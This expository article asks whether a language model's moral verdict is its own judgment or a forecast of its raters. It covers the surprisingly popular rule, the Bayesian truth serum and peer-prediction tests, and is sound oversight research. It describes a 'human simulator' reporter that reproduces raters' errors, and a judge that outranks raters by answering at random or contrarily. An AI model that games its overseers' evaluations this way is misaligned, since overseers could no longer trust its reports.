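# Telling a model's own moral verdict from its forecast of human verdicts

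## The verdict, the forecast and the raters' actual answers

People ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for moral advice. Developers train these models to predict text, then train them further on human ratings of their answers. When a model calls an act wrong, the answer may come from weighing the case or from predicting what its raters would say. Raters here are the people whose judgments the model predicts, or whose judgments developers used to train or score it. One proposed test asks the model for both its own verdict and its forecast of the raters' verdict, and studies the difference. The idea comes from survey methods, chiefly the surprisingly popular rule and the Bayesian truth serum, which use people's predictions of each other's answers to find knowledge that a majority vote misses.

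For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum, along with forum users' judgments of them. In one, a 16-year-old cashier finishes her first shift unaware that she had to keep the receipts for discounted drinks. Her supervisor, who is also her 20-year-old sister, files a disciplinary write-up, although the rules call for warnings first. A researcher can ask a model for its own verdict ("Was it wrong to file the write-up?") and for a forecast of human verdicts ("What share of people would say it was wrong?"). The model can answer "yes" and "about a third" without contradicting itself. Economists make the same distinction for people. In the framework of *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026), individuals form their own assessments of how appropriate an act is and hold separate beliefs about others'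 assessments.

### Why agreement with the raters cannot settle the matter

Suppose developers train a model on thousands of such cases, each labeled with the raters' answer, and the model then matches the raters on nearly all of them. It could be doing so because it judges well or because it predicts raters well.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, worked through the same problem for questions of fact. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. A part of the system called the reporter learns from examples labelled by people to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter could be what they call a direct translator, which answers from what the system has worked out about the vault, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would conclude.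 The two give different answers only where the video would fool a person. If people label every training example correctly, both reporters give the same answers on those examples and earn the same score, so the scores give no reason to expect one rather than the other. If people make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

Moral questions are harder in one respect, because nobody can check the answer by direct observation. The raters' answers are often the only answer key. If raters sometimes err, a model that judged for itself ought to differ from them somewhere, so a very high match might even be slight evidence that the model is predicting their answers.

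Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. An early system called Delphi shows how easily the two are confused. Its developers trained it on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports critics' objection that Delphi blurred description and prescription.

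### Three quantities on one scale

A "yes" and a percentage do not subtract, so the comparison needs a common scale. Let every rater mark how wrong the write-up was, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as wrong as can be). The model's own mark is V. Its forecast of the raters' average mark is F, and the average they in fact give is H. Then

V − H = (V − F) + (F − H)

The identity holds for any numbers because F cancels. V − H is the difference between the model's verdict and the raters' answers, which is all that an ordinary comparison with human answers measures. V − F is the gap between the model's verdict and its forecast, and F − H is the forecast error. If, for example, V = 90, F = 55 and H = 60, the model rates the act 30 points more harshly than the raters do, which is the sum of a gap of 35 and a forecast error of −5. The model predicted that the raters would judge the act much less harshly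 than it did, and its forecast was only 5 points too low.

The same departure of 30 can come about quite differently, and a departure of zero can hide a large gap:

| | V | F | H | Departure (V − H) | Gap (V − F) | Forecast error (F − H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure that the model forecast | 90 | 55 | 60 | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| Departure through misprediction | 90 | 88 | 60 | 30 | 2 | 28 |
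| Agreement that the model did not forecast | 60 | 85 | 60 | 0 | −25 | 25 |

In the middle row, the model gives nearly the answer it forecasts for the raters, and it differs from them because the forecast is wrong. Someone who looked only at V and H would conclude that the model has stricter morals than its raters in both this row and the top one. In the top row, the model disagrees with its raters knowingly, at least in the thin sense that its forecast implies the disagreement.

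Even good forecasters make errors this large. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.5 to "estimate the average rating that these U.S. respondents would give" to 555 everyday scenarios, which Americans had rated for appropriateness from 0 to 9. Overall, its forecasts were closer to the group average than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. Yet it forecast 2.73 for reading in church, where people gave 6.43, an error of −3.70, and 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, where people gave 7.72. If the model's own rating of reading in church had also been 2.73, its verdict would have equaled its forecast, and its whole difference from the participants would have been forecast error. Comparing its rating only with the participants' would make that error look like a stern view of reading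 in church.

The wording of the question also matters. Strimling and colleagues argue that rating an act as "appropriate" is more an estimate of a shared norm than a personal preference. If they are right, asking whether an act is appropriate is already close to asking for a forecast, so V and F will tend to match regardless of what the model does. "Is this wrong?" is a safer wording for the verdict, though some people will also read it as a question about shared norms.

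A forecast also needs a named group. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four models forecast the average ratings of 150 scenarios in each of 90 societies. On average, the forecasts differed between societies less than half as much as the survey answers did. When the researchers named no society, three of the models produced ratings closest to their own forecasts for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. These ratings matched Americans' actual answers less closely, with the United States ranking between 4th and 24th among the 90 surveyed societies. So a model's answer to a question that names no group can be closer to its forecast for one country than to that country's actual answers. These were ratings of appropriateness, and the resemblance does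 not prove that the models were forecasting Americans, but it makes that possibility hard to rule out for anyone who treats such ratings as the models' own views.

H is also uncertain. The dilemmas that Russo and colleagues collected have an average of 32 judgments each. Even if the raters were a random sample of the group, which forum users are not, a share of 60 percent among 32 people would have a standard error of about 9 points. With so few judgments, a forecast error of −5 on a single dilemma is indistinguishable from zero. The gap doesn't have this problem because it needs no survey, but without H nobody can tell whether the forecast used to calculate it was accurate.

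### Four things that can all read "90"

The 90 in the worked example was a rating of how wrong the act is. Studies of language models report other numbers that look similar. A model may answer "wrong" and state 90 percent confidence, answer "wrong" in 90 of 100 repeated runs, or forecast that 90 percent of people would say "wrong". Researchers also often record a plain "wrong" as 100. These numbers are not interchangeable. For example, a person can be 99 percent sure of an opinion and know that few people share it.

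Counting a model's repeated answers as if they came from different voters is a tempting mistake. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 separate calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70 and 30. They also compared two ways of estimating how Americans divided on 100 survey questions: pooling the replies of 100 simulated respondents, and asking the model once for the percentages. Pooling gave an error of 0.46 and the single request 0.22, measured as total variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same tendency in tests built from behavioural science. Asking for the percentages directly is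 therefore the better way to get a forecast.

Russo and colleagues put each moral dilemma to a model as many times as there were human judgments and compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the model and from people. The shares were close where people agreed with one another. On the most divided dilemmas, the average difference rose to about 34 points for the GPT models, which often repeated a single verdict. If 55 percent of people find an act acceptable and a model calls it acceptable in every run, the measure records a difference of 45 points, even though the model gave the majority's answer. It also doesn't show whether the model could have predicted the 55–45 split, because nobody asked for a forecast.

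Two readings of the same forecast can conflict. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models for the opinions of particular groups. They read the forecasts both from the percentages the model wrote out and from the probabilities it assigned to each answer option as its next word. The most likely answer differed between the two on 37 percent of questions from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion poll. The next-word probabilities were also concentrated on one or two options, while the written percentages were spread somewhat more evenly than people's real answers. An experimenter who took V from next-word probabilities and F from written percentages would therefore find many gaps between V and F, some of them caused only by the difference in method.

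### Predicted disagreement

Most moral questions that researchers put to models call for a yes or a no, which makes the size of V − F misleading. If "wrong" is scored as 100 and "not wrong" as 0, a model that answers "wrong" and forecasts that 80 percent of people will say the same has a gap of 20, even though it expects most people to agree with it. Any yes/no verdict produces a gap unless the model forecasts that everyone will agree with it.

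Predicted disagreement occurs when a model gives a verdict that it forecasts most raters would reject. Suppose the model calls the supervisor's write-up wrong. There is predicted disagreement if it forecasts that 35 percent of people would call the write-up wrong, but not if it forecasts 55 percent, because only the side of 50 percent matters. A model that simply gave the verdict it expected from most raters could not produce predicted disagreement, as long as it used the same expectation for both answers. Agreement is compatible with the verdict being either the model's own or a forecast of the majority's answer, so only predicted disagreement is evidence against the second explanation.

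A model that predicts most people will disagree with its verdict may still agree with the majority. Suppose it calls the write-up wrong and forecasts that 35 percent of people will do the same. If 60 percent do, the forecast was off and the verdict matches the majority's. Only the raters' actual answers can show whether the predicted disagreement is real. Easy cases will supply few examples of disagreement, because when nearly everyone gives the same verdict, a model that judges and a model that predicts will mostly both give it too.

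### What people judge and what people do

A forecast of people's verdicts is easy to confuse with a forecast of their conduct. Many people think it wrong to leave a friend's crime unreported but would still not report it. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, which distinguishes empirical expectations about what others will do from normative expectations about what others think one ought to do. F belongs with the normative expectations.

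*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows that a model's moral verdict can differ widely from its forecast of what people do. The study presented six models with scenarios about a witness to a crime, varying how serious the crime was and how close the witness was to the culprit. The models answered "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" and "Do you report it in that situation?" When the culprit was a best friend burgling a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people do not report, because of loyalty. Across all the cases, the models called reporting right more than 90 percent of the time but predicted that people report in about half of them.

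That difference of 40 points or more is not V − F, because the study did not ask the models the question the proposed test depends on, "What share of people would say that it is right to report?" The models may well have expected nearly everyone to say so. The study's check against human answers has a similar mismatch. Four annotators decided whether each of 80 cases *should* be reported, and the researchers compared those decisions with the models' predictions of whether people *do* report.

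With that question added, two things are still unknown. The first is whether a model can give its verdict and its forecast separately, without one answer just copying the other. The second is whether a gap between them, if it appeared reliably in cases where the forecast had proved accurate, would indicate that the model has information its raters lack. Even if the model can answer separately, a steady gap could also come from rules that the developer trained in, or from a forecast about the general public when the verdict tracks a different set of raters.

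## Theory: how predictions of other people's answers can reveal a correct minority

The survey methods behind the proposed test are easiest to follow on a question of fact. Most Americans say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, although the capital is Harrisburg. Many of them probably remember only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. A vote counts everyone equally, so the better-informed minority loses.

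*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a way to find the right answer to a question without looking it up. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how the others will answer, which is called a meta-prediction. The surprisingly popular (SP) rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted on average.

In one of their surveys, 67 percent of respondents said yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and on average respondents predicted that 77 percent would say yes (Prelec, 2019, *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*). "No", the correct answer, got 33 percent of the votes against a predicted 23 percent, so the SP rule chooses it. Respondents also answered whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. For that question, 64 percent said yes and the average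 prediction was 59 percent, so the rule keeps the majority's answer.

The predictions for Philadelphia were high because yes and no voters both expected most people to say yes. The yes voters thought nearly everyone would agree with them. The no voters expected to be in the minority, presumably because someone who knows about Harrisburg can also guess that many others don't.

### Two coins

Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with two biased coins. Each person votes by tossing a coin, and everyone tosses the same one. In the actual world, where Philadelphia is not the capital, the coin comes up "yes" 60 percent of the time. In a counterfactual world where Philadelphia is the capital, it comes up "yes" 90 percent of the time, because nobody has learned that the capital is another city. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict something between 60 and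 90. The actual share of yes votes, 60 percent, is below every such prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, also considers the case where Philadelphia is the capital. Then 90 percent would say yes and predictions would again fall between 60 and 90 percent, so "yes" would be surprisingly popular. The SP rule gives the right answer in both cases, while the majority says yes in both and is wrong when Philadelphia is not the capital.

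A large majority can therefore be evidence against the answer it supports. In another of McCoy's examples, 65 percent of doctors would call a certain tumour malignant if it were benign, and 90 percent would if it were malignant. If 65 percent call it malignant, anyone who knows both percentages can tell from the votes alone that it is benign. An outsider who doesn't know them can use the doctors' predictions of each other's answers instead.

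### The Philadelphia question with exact numbers

The coin story doesn't explain how people arrive at their predictions. To explain this, Prelec and colleagues assume that respondents follow Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. All respondents start from the same probabilities, their common prior, which reflects what everybody knows, such as that Philadelphia is a big city. In this example, the prior probability that Philadelphia is the capital is 7/12. Each person then gets one piece of private evidence and votes accordingly. 20/21 of people get evidence for "yes" if Philadelphia is the capital, and 2/3 do if it is not.

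A person with evidence for "yes" calculates the probability that "yes" is true as

(7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3

and votes yes with a confidence of 2/3. The same calculation gives a person with evidence for "no" a confidence of 5/6 in "no".

Each person predicts the vote by averaging the two worlds, weighting each by how likely it now seems:

- A yes voter predicts 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7 yes votes.
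- A no voter predicts 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7 yes votes.

Since Philadelphia is not the capital, 2/3 of respondents vote yes and 1/3 vote no. The average predicted share of yes votes is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21, or about 81 percent. The actual share is 67 percent, so the SP rule selects "no."

For the Columbia question, Prelec and colleagues chose numbers that produce exactly the same votes and confidences:

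| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of "yes" | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Yes votes if "yes" is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Yes votes if "no" is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Correct answer | no | yes |
| Actual yes votes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Yes voters' confidence in "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| No voters' confidence in "no" | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes voters' prediction of yes votes | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| No voters' prediction of yes votes | 5/7 | 1/4 |
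| Average prediction of yes votes | 17/21 | 5/12 |

The votes and confidences are the same for both questions, so any rule that uses only these must give both questions the same answer and get one wrong. Majority voting gives "yes" for both, which is wrong for Philadelphia, while choosing the more confident camp gives "no" for both, which is wrong for Columbia. Averaging everyone's probability of "yes" gives exactly 1/2 for both. Only the predictions differ. For Columbia, respondents expected 42 percent of the votes to be "yes" and 67 percent were, so the SP rule chooses "yes".

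### What the theorems say

The first theorem of Prelec and colleagues shows that this failure is general. Given any distribution of votes and confidences, even from infinitely many perfect reasoners, each possible answer is correct under some set of starting assumptions that would have produced exactly those data. The proof constructs these assumptions. To find the prior probability of an answer, it divides each camp's share of the vote by the probability that camp gives to the answer, adds the results, and divides one by the sum. With the numbers above, "yes" gives (2/3)/(2/3) + (1/3)/(1/6) = 3, so its prior is 1/3, as in the Columbia question. "No" gives (2/3)/(1/3) + (1/3)/(5/6) = 12/5, so its prior is 5/12, as in the Philadelphia question.

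The second theorem justifies the SP rule. With two possible answers, respondents on average underestimate the vote for the correct one, unless everyone votes for it. The proof starts from the fact that people who vote for an answer think it more probable than people who vote against it. By Bayes' rule, votes for that answer must then be more common in the world where it is true than in the world where it is false. Each respondent's prediction is an average of the vote shares in the two worlds. For the correct answer, this average can't exceed the actual share, and it is lower unless the respondent is certain which world is actual.

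With three or more answers, several can beat their predictions at once. The third theorem replaces the simple comparison with what Prelec and colleagues call a prediction-normalized vote. For two answers, the score for "no" is

(share voting no) × (1 + no voters' prediction of yes votes / yes voters' prediction of no votes)

and for each further answer, the bracket gains another ratio of the same form. For Philadelphia, "no" scores 1/3 × (1 + (5/7)/(1/7)) = 2, and "yes" scores 2/3 × (1 + (1/7)/(5/7)) = 0.8. The ratio of the scores is 2.5. No voters gave the truth a probability of 5/6 and yes voters gave it 1/3, which is also a ratio of 2.5. The method has found which respondents put most probability on the truth, and by what factor, although the formula contains no information about what the truth is.

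The method picks the correct answer only if the people who vote for each answer give that answer more probability than anyone else does. This condition can fail when there are three answers. Suppose A is correct and A's voters give it a probability of 40 percent. B's voters give A 45 percent, but they vote for B because they give B 55 percent. B's voters put the most probability on the correct answer, so the method would choose B.

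Prelec and colleagues claim only that the SP rule picks the best answer given the evidence available to respondents. If nobody in the survey had heard of Harrisburg, the votes would look the same as if Philadelphia were the capital, and the rule would choose "yes". They suggest including this qualification in the question, for example by asking whether something is more likely than not "given current evidence".

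The SP rule also needs no answer key, so it can be applied to historical disputes, legal questions and claims about what a policy would have done. A prediction market, in which people trade bets on an outcome, can let a few informed people outweigh the majority too, but only if somebody can eventually check the outcome and pay the winners.

### The Bayesian truth serum

A respondent who wants "no" to win under the SP rule can cheat by predicting that hardly anyone will say no. Paying people for accurate predictions discourages this, but it gives them no reason to answer the question itself honestly. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (BTS), published in *Science* in 2004, is a scoring rule that encourages both accurate predictions and honest answers. It is one of the peer prediction methods, which need no answer key because they score answers by how well they help to predict other people's answers.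 An earlier method of this kind required the organiser to know the respondents' common prior, whereas BTS requires the organiser to know only the possible answers.

Prelec gives the score of a respondent who chooses answer k as

log(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j log(p_j / x_j)

where x_j is the share of respondents who choose answer j, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k, and p_j is this respondent's own prediction for answer j. The sum runs over all the answers. The part before the plus sign is the information score, which is positive when the chosen answer is more common than predicted. The rest is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

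In the Philadelphia example, the geometric means of the predictions are 0.807 for "yes" and 0.180 for "no". With natural logarithms, a yes voter's information score is log(0.667/0.807) = −0.19 and a no voter's is log(0.333/0.180) = 0.62. The full scores, with totals rounded after adding, are:

| | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes voter | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.31 |
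| No voter | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.61 |

The totals differ by 0.92, which is the logarithm of 2.5, the same factor as before. Prelec states more generally that when everyone answers honestly, a respondent's score equals the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual distribution of opinions, plus a constant shared by all respondents. If that distribution determines the correct answer, the scores rank respondents by how much probability they gave that answer.

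Nobody knows these scores when answering, so honesty has to pay on average, given what each person believes. In the Philadelphia example, if everyone else is honest, the expected information scores are:

| | If she answers "yes" | If she answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Her evidence favours "yes" | 0.01 | −0.55 |
| Her evidence favours "no" | −0.14 | 0.32 |

Each respondent expects the highest score from giving the answer she believes. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by being dishonest while everyone else is honest. The person with evidence for "no" expects 71 percent of people to say yes, but still expects a higher score from saying no. Her own opinion is a sample of one from the population, so she expects more no votes than other people predict on average. The information score rewards answers that are more common than predicted, whether or not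 most people give them. She also has a reason to predict other people's answers honestly, because she expects the highest prediction score from stating the shares she actually expects.

Prelec's proof assumes an infinite sample and respondents who care only about their scores. The equilibrium is unique except for relabelling. If everybody swapped "yes" and "no" in their answers and adjusted their predictions to match, their scores would be the same.

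### Rewarding honesty and finding the truth

The yes voters in the Philadelphia example are honest but wrong. Under BTS, answering honestly gave them the highest expected score given their evidence, yet they scored −0.31. Honest answers can help find the truth, but only if the question has one correct answer for everybody.

Prelec separates questions on which the truth depends on the person from questions on which it doesn't. Two examples of the first kind are "Would you vote in favor of referendum proposition X?" and "Have you had more than twenty sexual partners over the past year?" Suppose that 10 percent say yes to the question about partners, when the average prediction was 4 percent. "Yes" is then surprisingly popular, which shows that people underestimated how common the behaviour is. The other 90 percent can still be right about their own lives. BTS can encourage honest answers to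 such questions, but the SP rule doesn't apply because there is no single correct answer to identify. The capital of Pennsylvania is the same for everyone, so both methods apply to a question about it. A moral question could belong to either group, depending on whether one thinks it has an answer that holds for everybody.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee for the SP rule rests on four assumptions. First, votes for an answer are more frequent when it is true than when it is false. Second, there are very many respondents. Third, respondents have a common prior and know how likely each kind of evidence is in each possible world. Fourth, their evidence is conditionally independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, knowing one person's evidence does not help predict another's.

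The assumption about votes is weaker than the one behind the usual defence of majority rule, Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which supposes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) gives an example in which that is false. Answers A and B start out equally likely, and evidence for A reaches 80 percent of people if A is true and 70 percent if B is true. If B is true, 70 percent vote for A and the majority is wrong. But respondents predict on average that A will get about 75 percent, because it would get 80 percent if it were true. A falls short of that prediction, so the SP rule correctly chooses B. The rule can fail if the evidence reaches more people when A is false than when A is true, and people still mistake it for evidence for A. For example, if it reaches 70 percent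 of people when A is true and 80 percent when B is true, then A gets 80 percent of the vote when B is true. That is higher than any prediction between 70 and 80 percent, so the rule wrongly chooses A.

In the original version of this example, the expected shortfall for A is only 5 points, and with 30 respondents chance alone can easily shift the vote by that much. The SP rule picks the wrong answer if A gets 23 or more votes, which happens about 28 percent of the time. With 300 respondents, it is wrong about 3 percent of the time. Prelec and colleagues simulated many such problems with randomly chosen priors and coins. Individuals were right 75 percent of the time and majorities 86 percent, while the SP rule was almost infallible in large samples. With 50 questions and 30 respondents, its advantage over majority voting was statistically significant in only 392 of 1,000 simulated studies,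 although majority voting was never significantly better. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) proves that in small groups whose members differ in what they know, some loss compared with an ideal rule (regret) is unavoidable, even with predictions of other people's answers.

Shared knowledge of the two worlds is harder to ensure. McCoy imagines a secret sect whose leader has told its members that the world will end tomorrow. If 2 percent of people belong to the sect and answer yes to "Will the world end tomorrow?", while the average prediction for "yes" is half a percent, "yes" gets four times its predicted vote and the SP rule selects it as the correct answer. The members' distinctive belief is false, and it is surprisingly popular only because outsiders don't know how many members there are.

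People who know the right answer can also make the SP rule fail by assuming that everyone else knows it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In the Philadelphia example, the no voters predict that 71 percent of people will vote yes. If they predicted less than 29 percent, the average prediction would fall below the actual 67 percent, and the rule would choose "yes". So the rule requires the informed minority to know roughly how common the wrong answer is.

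The ordinary false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's own answer, is less of a problem than it sounds. McCoy and Prelec cite an experiment in which students were asked whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". About half said they would, and they predicted that 61 percent of other students would too. Those who refused predicted that only 30 percent would. Such a difference can be rational, because one's own answer is evidence about other people's. The ideal respondents in the Philadelphia example also differ, predicting 86 and 71 percent.

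Lazy or simplified predictions also have a limited effect on the result. If every respondent predicted the vote only for the world she thought more likely, the average prediction for Philadelphia would be 86 percent and "no" would still win. Respondents who find the task too hard may say 50 percent. If every respondent did this, the SP rule would become majority voting. In the Philadelphia example, the answer would change only if nearly half of each camp did so.

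Correlated evidence is a more serious problem, because adding respondents doesn't reduce it. In the example of the coins that come up "yes" 60 or 90 percent of the time, suppose that a popular website sometimes wrongly lists Philadelphia as the capital, which pushes the yes vote up to 95 percent. People know that this can happen but not whether it has. Their predictions are averages of 60, 90 and 95, so they stay below 95. Whenever the website has the error, "yes" is more common than predicted and the SP rule chooses it, even with a million respondents, because they in effect share a single piece of wrong evidence.

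### Later refinements

Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, developed a method called population-mean-based aggregation that works for any finite number of answers. Respondents state probabilities instead of voting, and some of them also predict the average probability that the group will state. Each prediction combines what the average would be if each answer were correct, weighted by the probability the respondent gives that answer. With as many sufficiently different respondents as there are possible answers, the organiser can solve for the average under each answer and see which one matches the real average.

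In the Philadelphia example, a yes voter gives "yes" 2/3 and predicts an average of 25/42, and a no voter gives it 1/6 and predicts 11/21. Let a be the average if "yes" is true and b the average if "no" is true. Then

2/3 a + 1/3 b = 25/42 and 1/6 a + 5/6 b = 11/21

which gives a = 9/14, or about 64 percent, and b = 1/2. The real average is 1/2, so the answer is "no". The average probability was useless on its own, but it settles the question once the predictions show what it would have been in each world.

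Chen and colleagues also weaken some of the assumptions. Each person's evidence may be correlated with that of a limited number of others, though they warn that the method is unsuitable where everyone relies on the same few news sources. A version that uses predictions from the whole group still works when people are wrong about what others believe, as long as the average errors for any two worlds add up to less than the difference between the true averages in those worlds. For Philadelphia that difference is 14 points, so the method would still give the right answer if people overestimated the average by 5 points in one world and 6 in the other. This version again requires conditionally independent evidence.

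McCoy and Prelec's statistical model treats votes and predictions as noisy versions of what ideal respondents would report, and uses them to infer the prior, the percentages for each world, and the true answer. It gives a probability for each answer, whereas the SP rule only selects one answer. If the same people answer many questions, the model also estimates each person's expertise. Prelec lists later versions of BTS, including some that work with finite samples and one for two-answer questions that doesn't use predictions.

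## Theory: what one judge's two answers can and cannot show

The surprisingly popular (SP) rule compares what many people answer with what they predict others will answer. A language model that gives a verdict and a forecast is a single respondent, and the rule is useless with only one. Whatever answer the model gives has 100 percent of the vote, so it counts as surprisingly popular whenever the model forecasts less than 100 percent agreement. Combining the model's forecast with the raters' votes doesn't help either. If the model forecasts that 55 percent of raters will call an act wrong and 60 percent do, "wrong" is more popular than forecast, but the 5-point gap is just the model's forecast error, and it would disappear if the forecast were perfect.

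One idea behind the Philadelphia example might still carry over, namely that people who know the right answer can foresee the common mistake, but people who make the mistake can't foresee the right answer. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) turns this into an explicit assumption that people who have more expertise, or make more effort, know the beliefs of people with less. Its example is the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but those who know the answer is Maine also know that most people will say Florida.

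### Who can predict whom

In *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2021) built a model of this idea around a geometry puzzle. They asked university students how many times a small circle turns when it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. Of these students, 134 answered 3 and only 16 gave the correct answer, 4. The small circle would turn three times along a straight line as long as the large circle's circumference, and bending that line into a circle adds a fourth turn.

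In the model, respondents belong to types, and each type has its own way of reaching an answer, called an oracle. To predict what somebody else will answer, a respondent runs an oracle, either her own or another type's, and reports the result. The prediction is a single answer and not a percentage. Three matrices describe the process:

- W has a row for each type and a column for each answer. Its entries w_t(a) are the probabilities that type t gives answer a.
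- Λ has a row and a column for each type. Its entries are the probabilities that a respondent belongs to type t and predicts with the oracle of type t′.
- M has a row and a column for each answer. Its entries are the probabilities that a respondent answers a and predicts g.

The three are related by

M = WᵀΛW, or, entry by entry, M(a, g) = Σ w_t(a) Λ(t, t′) w_t′(g)

where the sum runs over all pairs of types. The key assumption is that less sophisticated types can never run the oracles of more sophisticated ones. With the types in the right order, every entry of Λ below the diagonal is therefore zero.

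In the running example of Kong and colleagues, 70 percent of respondents are of a quick type that answers 3 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2. They always predict with their own oracle. The other 30 percent are of a careful type that always answers 4. Half the time they predict that others will reason as they do, and half the time they run the quick type's oracle. The share of respondents who answer 4 and predict 3 is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12 percent. Nobody answers 3 and predicts 4, because a quick respondent would have to run the careful oracle to do so. The whole of M, in percent, is:

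| | Predicts 4 | Predicts 3 | Predicts 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 4 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Answers 3 | 0 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Answers 6 | 0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

An organiser who sees only this table can recover the hierarchy. The ranking algorithm of Kong and colleagues picks the order of answers with the largest sum of squares on and above the diagonal. It puts 4 first because moving 4 down would push the 12 and the 3 below the diagonal and bring only zeros above it. The answers 3 and 6 tie because the same type gives both. In tests on people, the top-ranked answer was correct more often than the most common answer.

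The theoretical model doesn't always rank the types. If no type can predict any other, Λ is diagonal and every order fits equally well. The most sophisticated type also doesn't have to predict every other type. In a probability puzzle about a taxi and an eyewitness, people who gave the correct answer of 41 percent predicted the common mistake, 80 percent, but not the rarer answers of 12 and 20 percent, which people who answered 80 percent did predict. So a language model that fails to predict some raters' answers may still be better informed than those raters.

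A single judge provides very little of this table. A model that answers 4 and predicts 3 adds one entry to the top row, but the ranking depends just as much on the zero in the row below, which only people who answer 3 can provide.

Kong and Schoenebeck assume that experts can predict non-experts. Ranking people by their predictions requires the converse, that whoever can predict the others knows more about the question, which doesn't follow. McCoy's doomsday sect would rank highly because its members know what everyone else thinks about the end of the world, while few outsiders would predict the sect's answer. A pollster can forecast a vote on nuclear power without knowing any physics. Language models may be more like the pollster, since developers train them on huge amounts of text by the kind of people whose answers the models forecast. They could have learned which answers people give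 without having worked out where those people go wrong. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models were much better at predicting how a group of models would answer than at judging which answers were correct.

### The two-way test

The simplest version of the idea needs only two people. Qiu, Carroll and Allen describe it in their slides for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, which accompany their paper *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026). Alice and Bob each answer a question and predict the other's answer. Alice counts as the stronger expert if she predicts Bob's answer correctly and he fails to predict hers. On the circle puzzle, Alice might answer 4 and predict that Bob will answer 3, while Bob answers 3 and predicts that Alice will also answer 3. This ranks Alice above Bob without anyone having to solve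 the puzzle, which is useful when the answer key may be wrong. The puzzle appeared in the SAT, the American college entrance test, in 1982, and according to the slides, the person who set it had the wrong answer.

If Alice is a language model and Bob is a rater, the two-way test requires each to predict the other's verdict, but the proposed test of moral verdicts doesn't ask the rater to predict the model's. Suppose the model calls an act wrong and correctly forecasts that the rater will not. If the rater expected the model to agree with him, the two-way test ranks the model above him. But he may have known that chatbots tend to condemn such acts and predicted the model's verdict correctly, in which case the test ranks neither above the other.

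Even the complete version, in which Qiu and colleagues consider rewarding Alice and Bob for predicting each other and for being hard to predict, has a serious flaw. They point out that a judge can exploit it by predicting honestly but answering the question at random. If Alice always predicts Bob correctly and tosses a coin to answer a yes/no question, she outranks him whenever he predicts her answer wrongly, which is half the time, and he never outranks her. With 50 possible answers, as in the question about Africa, she outranks him 98 percent of the time if she picks each with equal probability.

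Alice can outrank Bob more reliably by contradicting him than by answering at random. If she predicts his answer and gives the opposite one, and he expects her to agree with him, she outranks him on every yes/no question, including those he gets right. Repeating the questions would expose the coin-tosser, whose answers change from one run to the next, but not the contrarian. So a model can forecast its raters accurately and often disagree with them without having any insight into the questions. According to Qiu and colleagues, such cases are excluded if both parties are honest, start from the same prior and reason as ideal Bayesians. They doubt that the test can be useful in practice for overseeing AI systems until it works without these assumptions.

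### Scoring an answer by what it reveals about other answers

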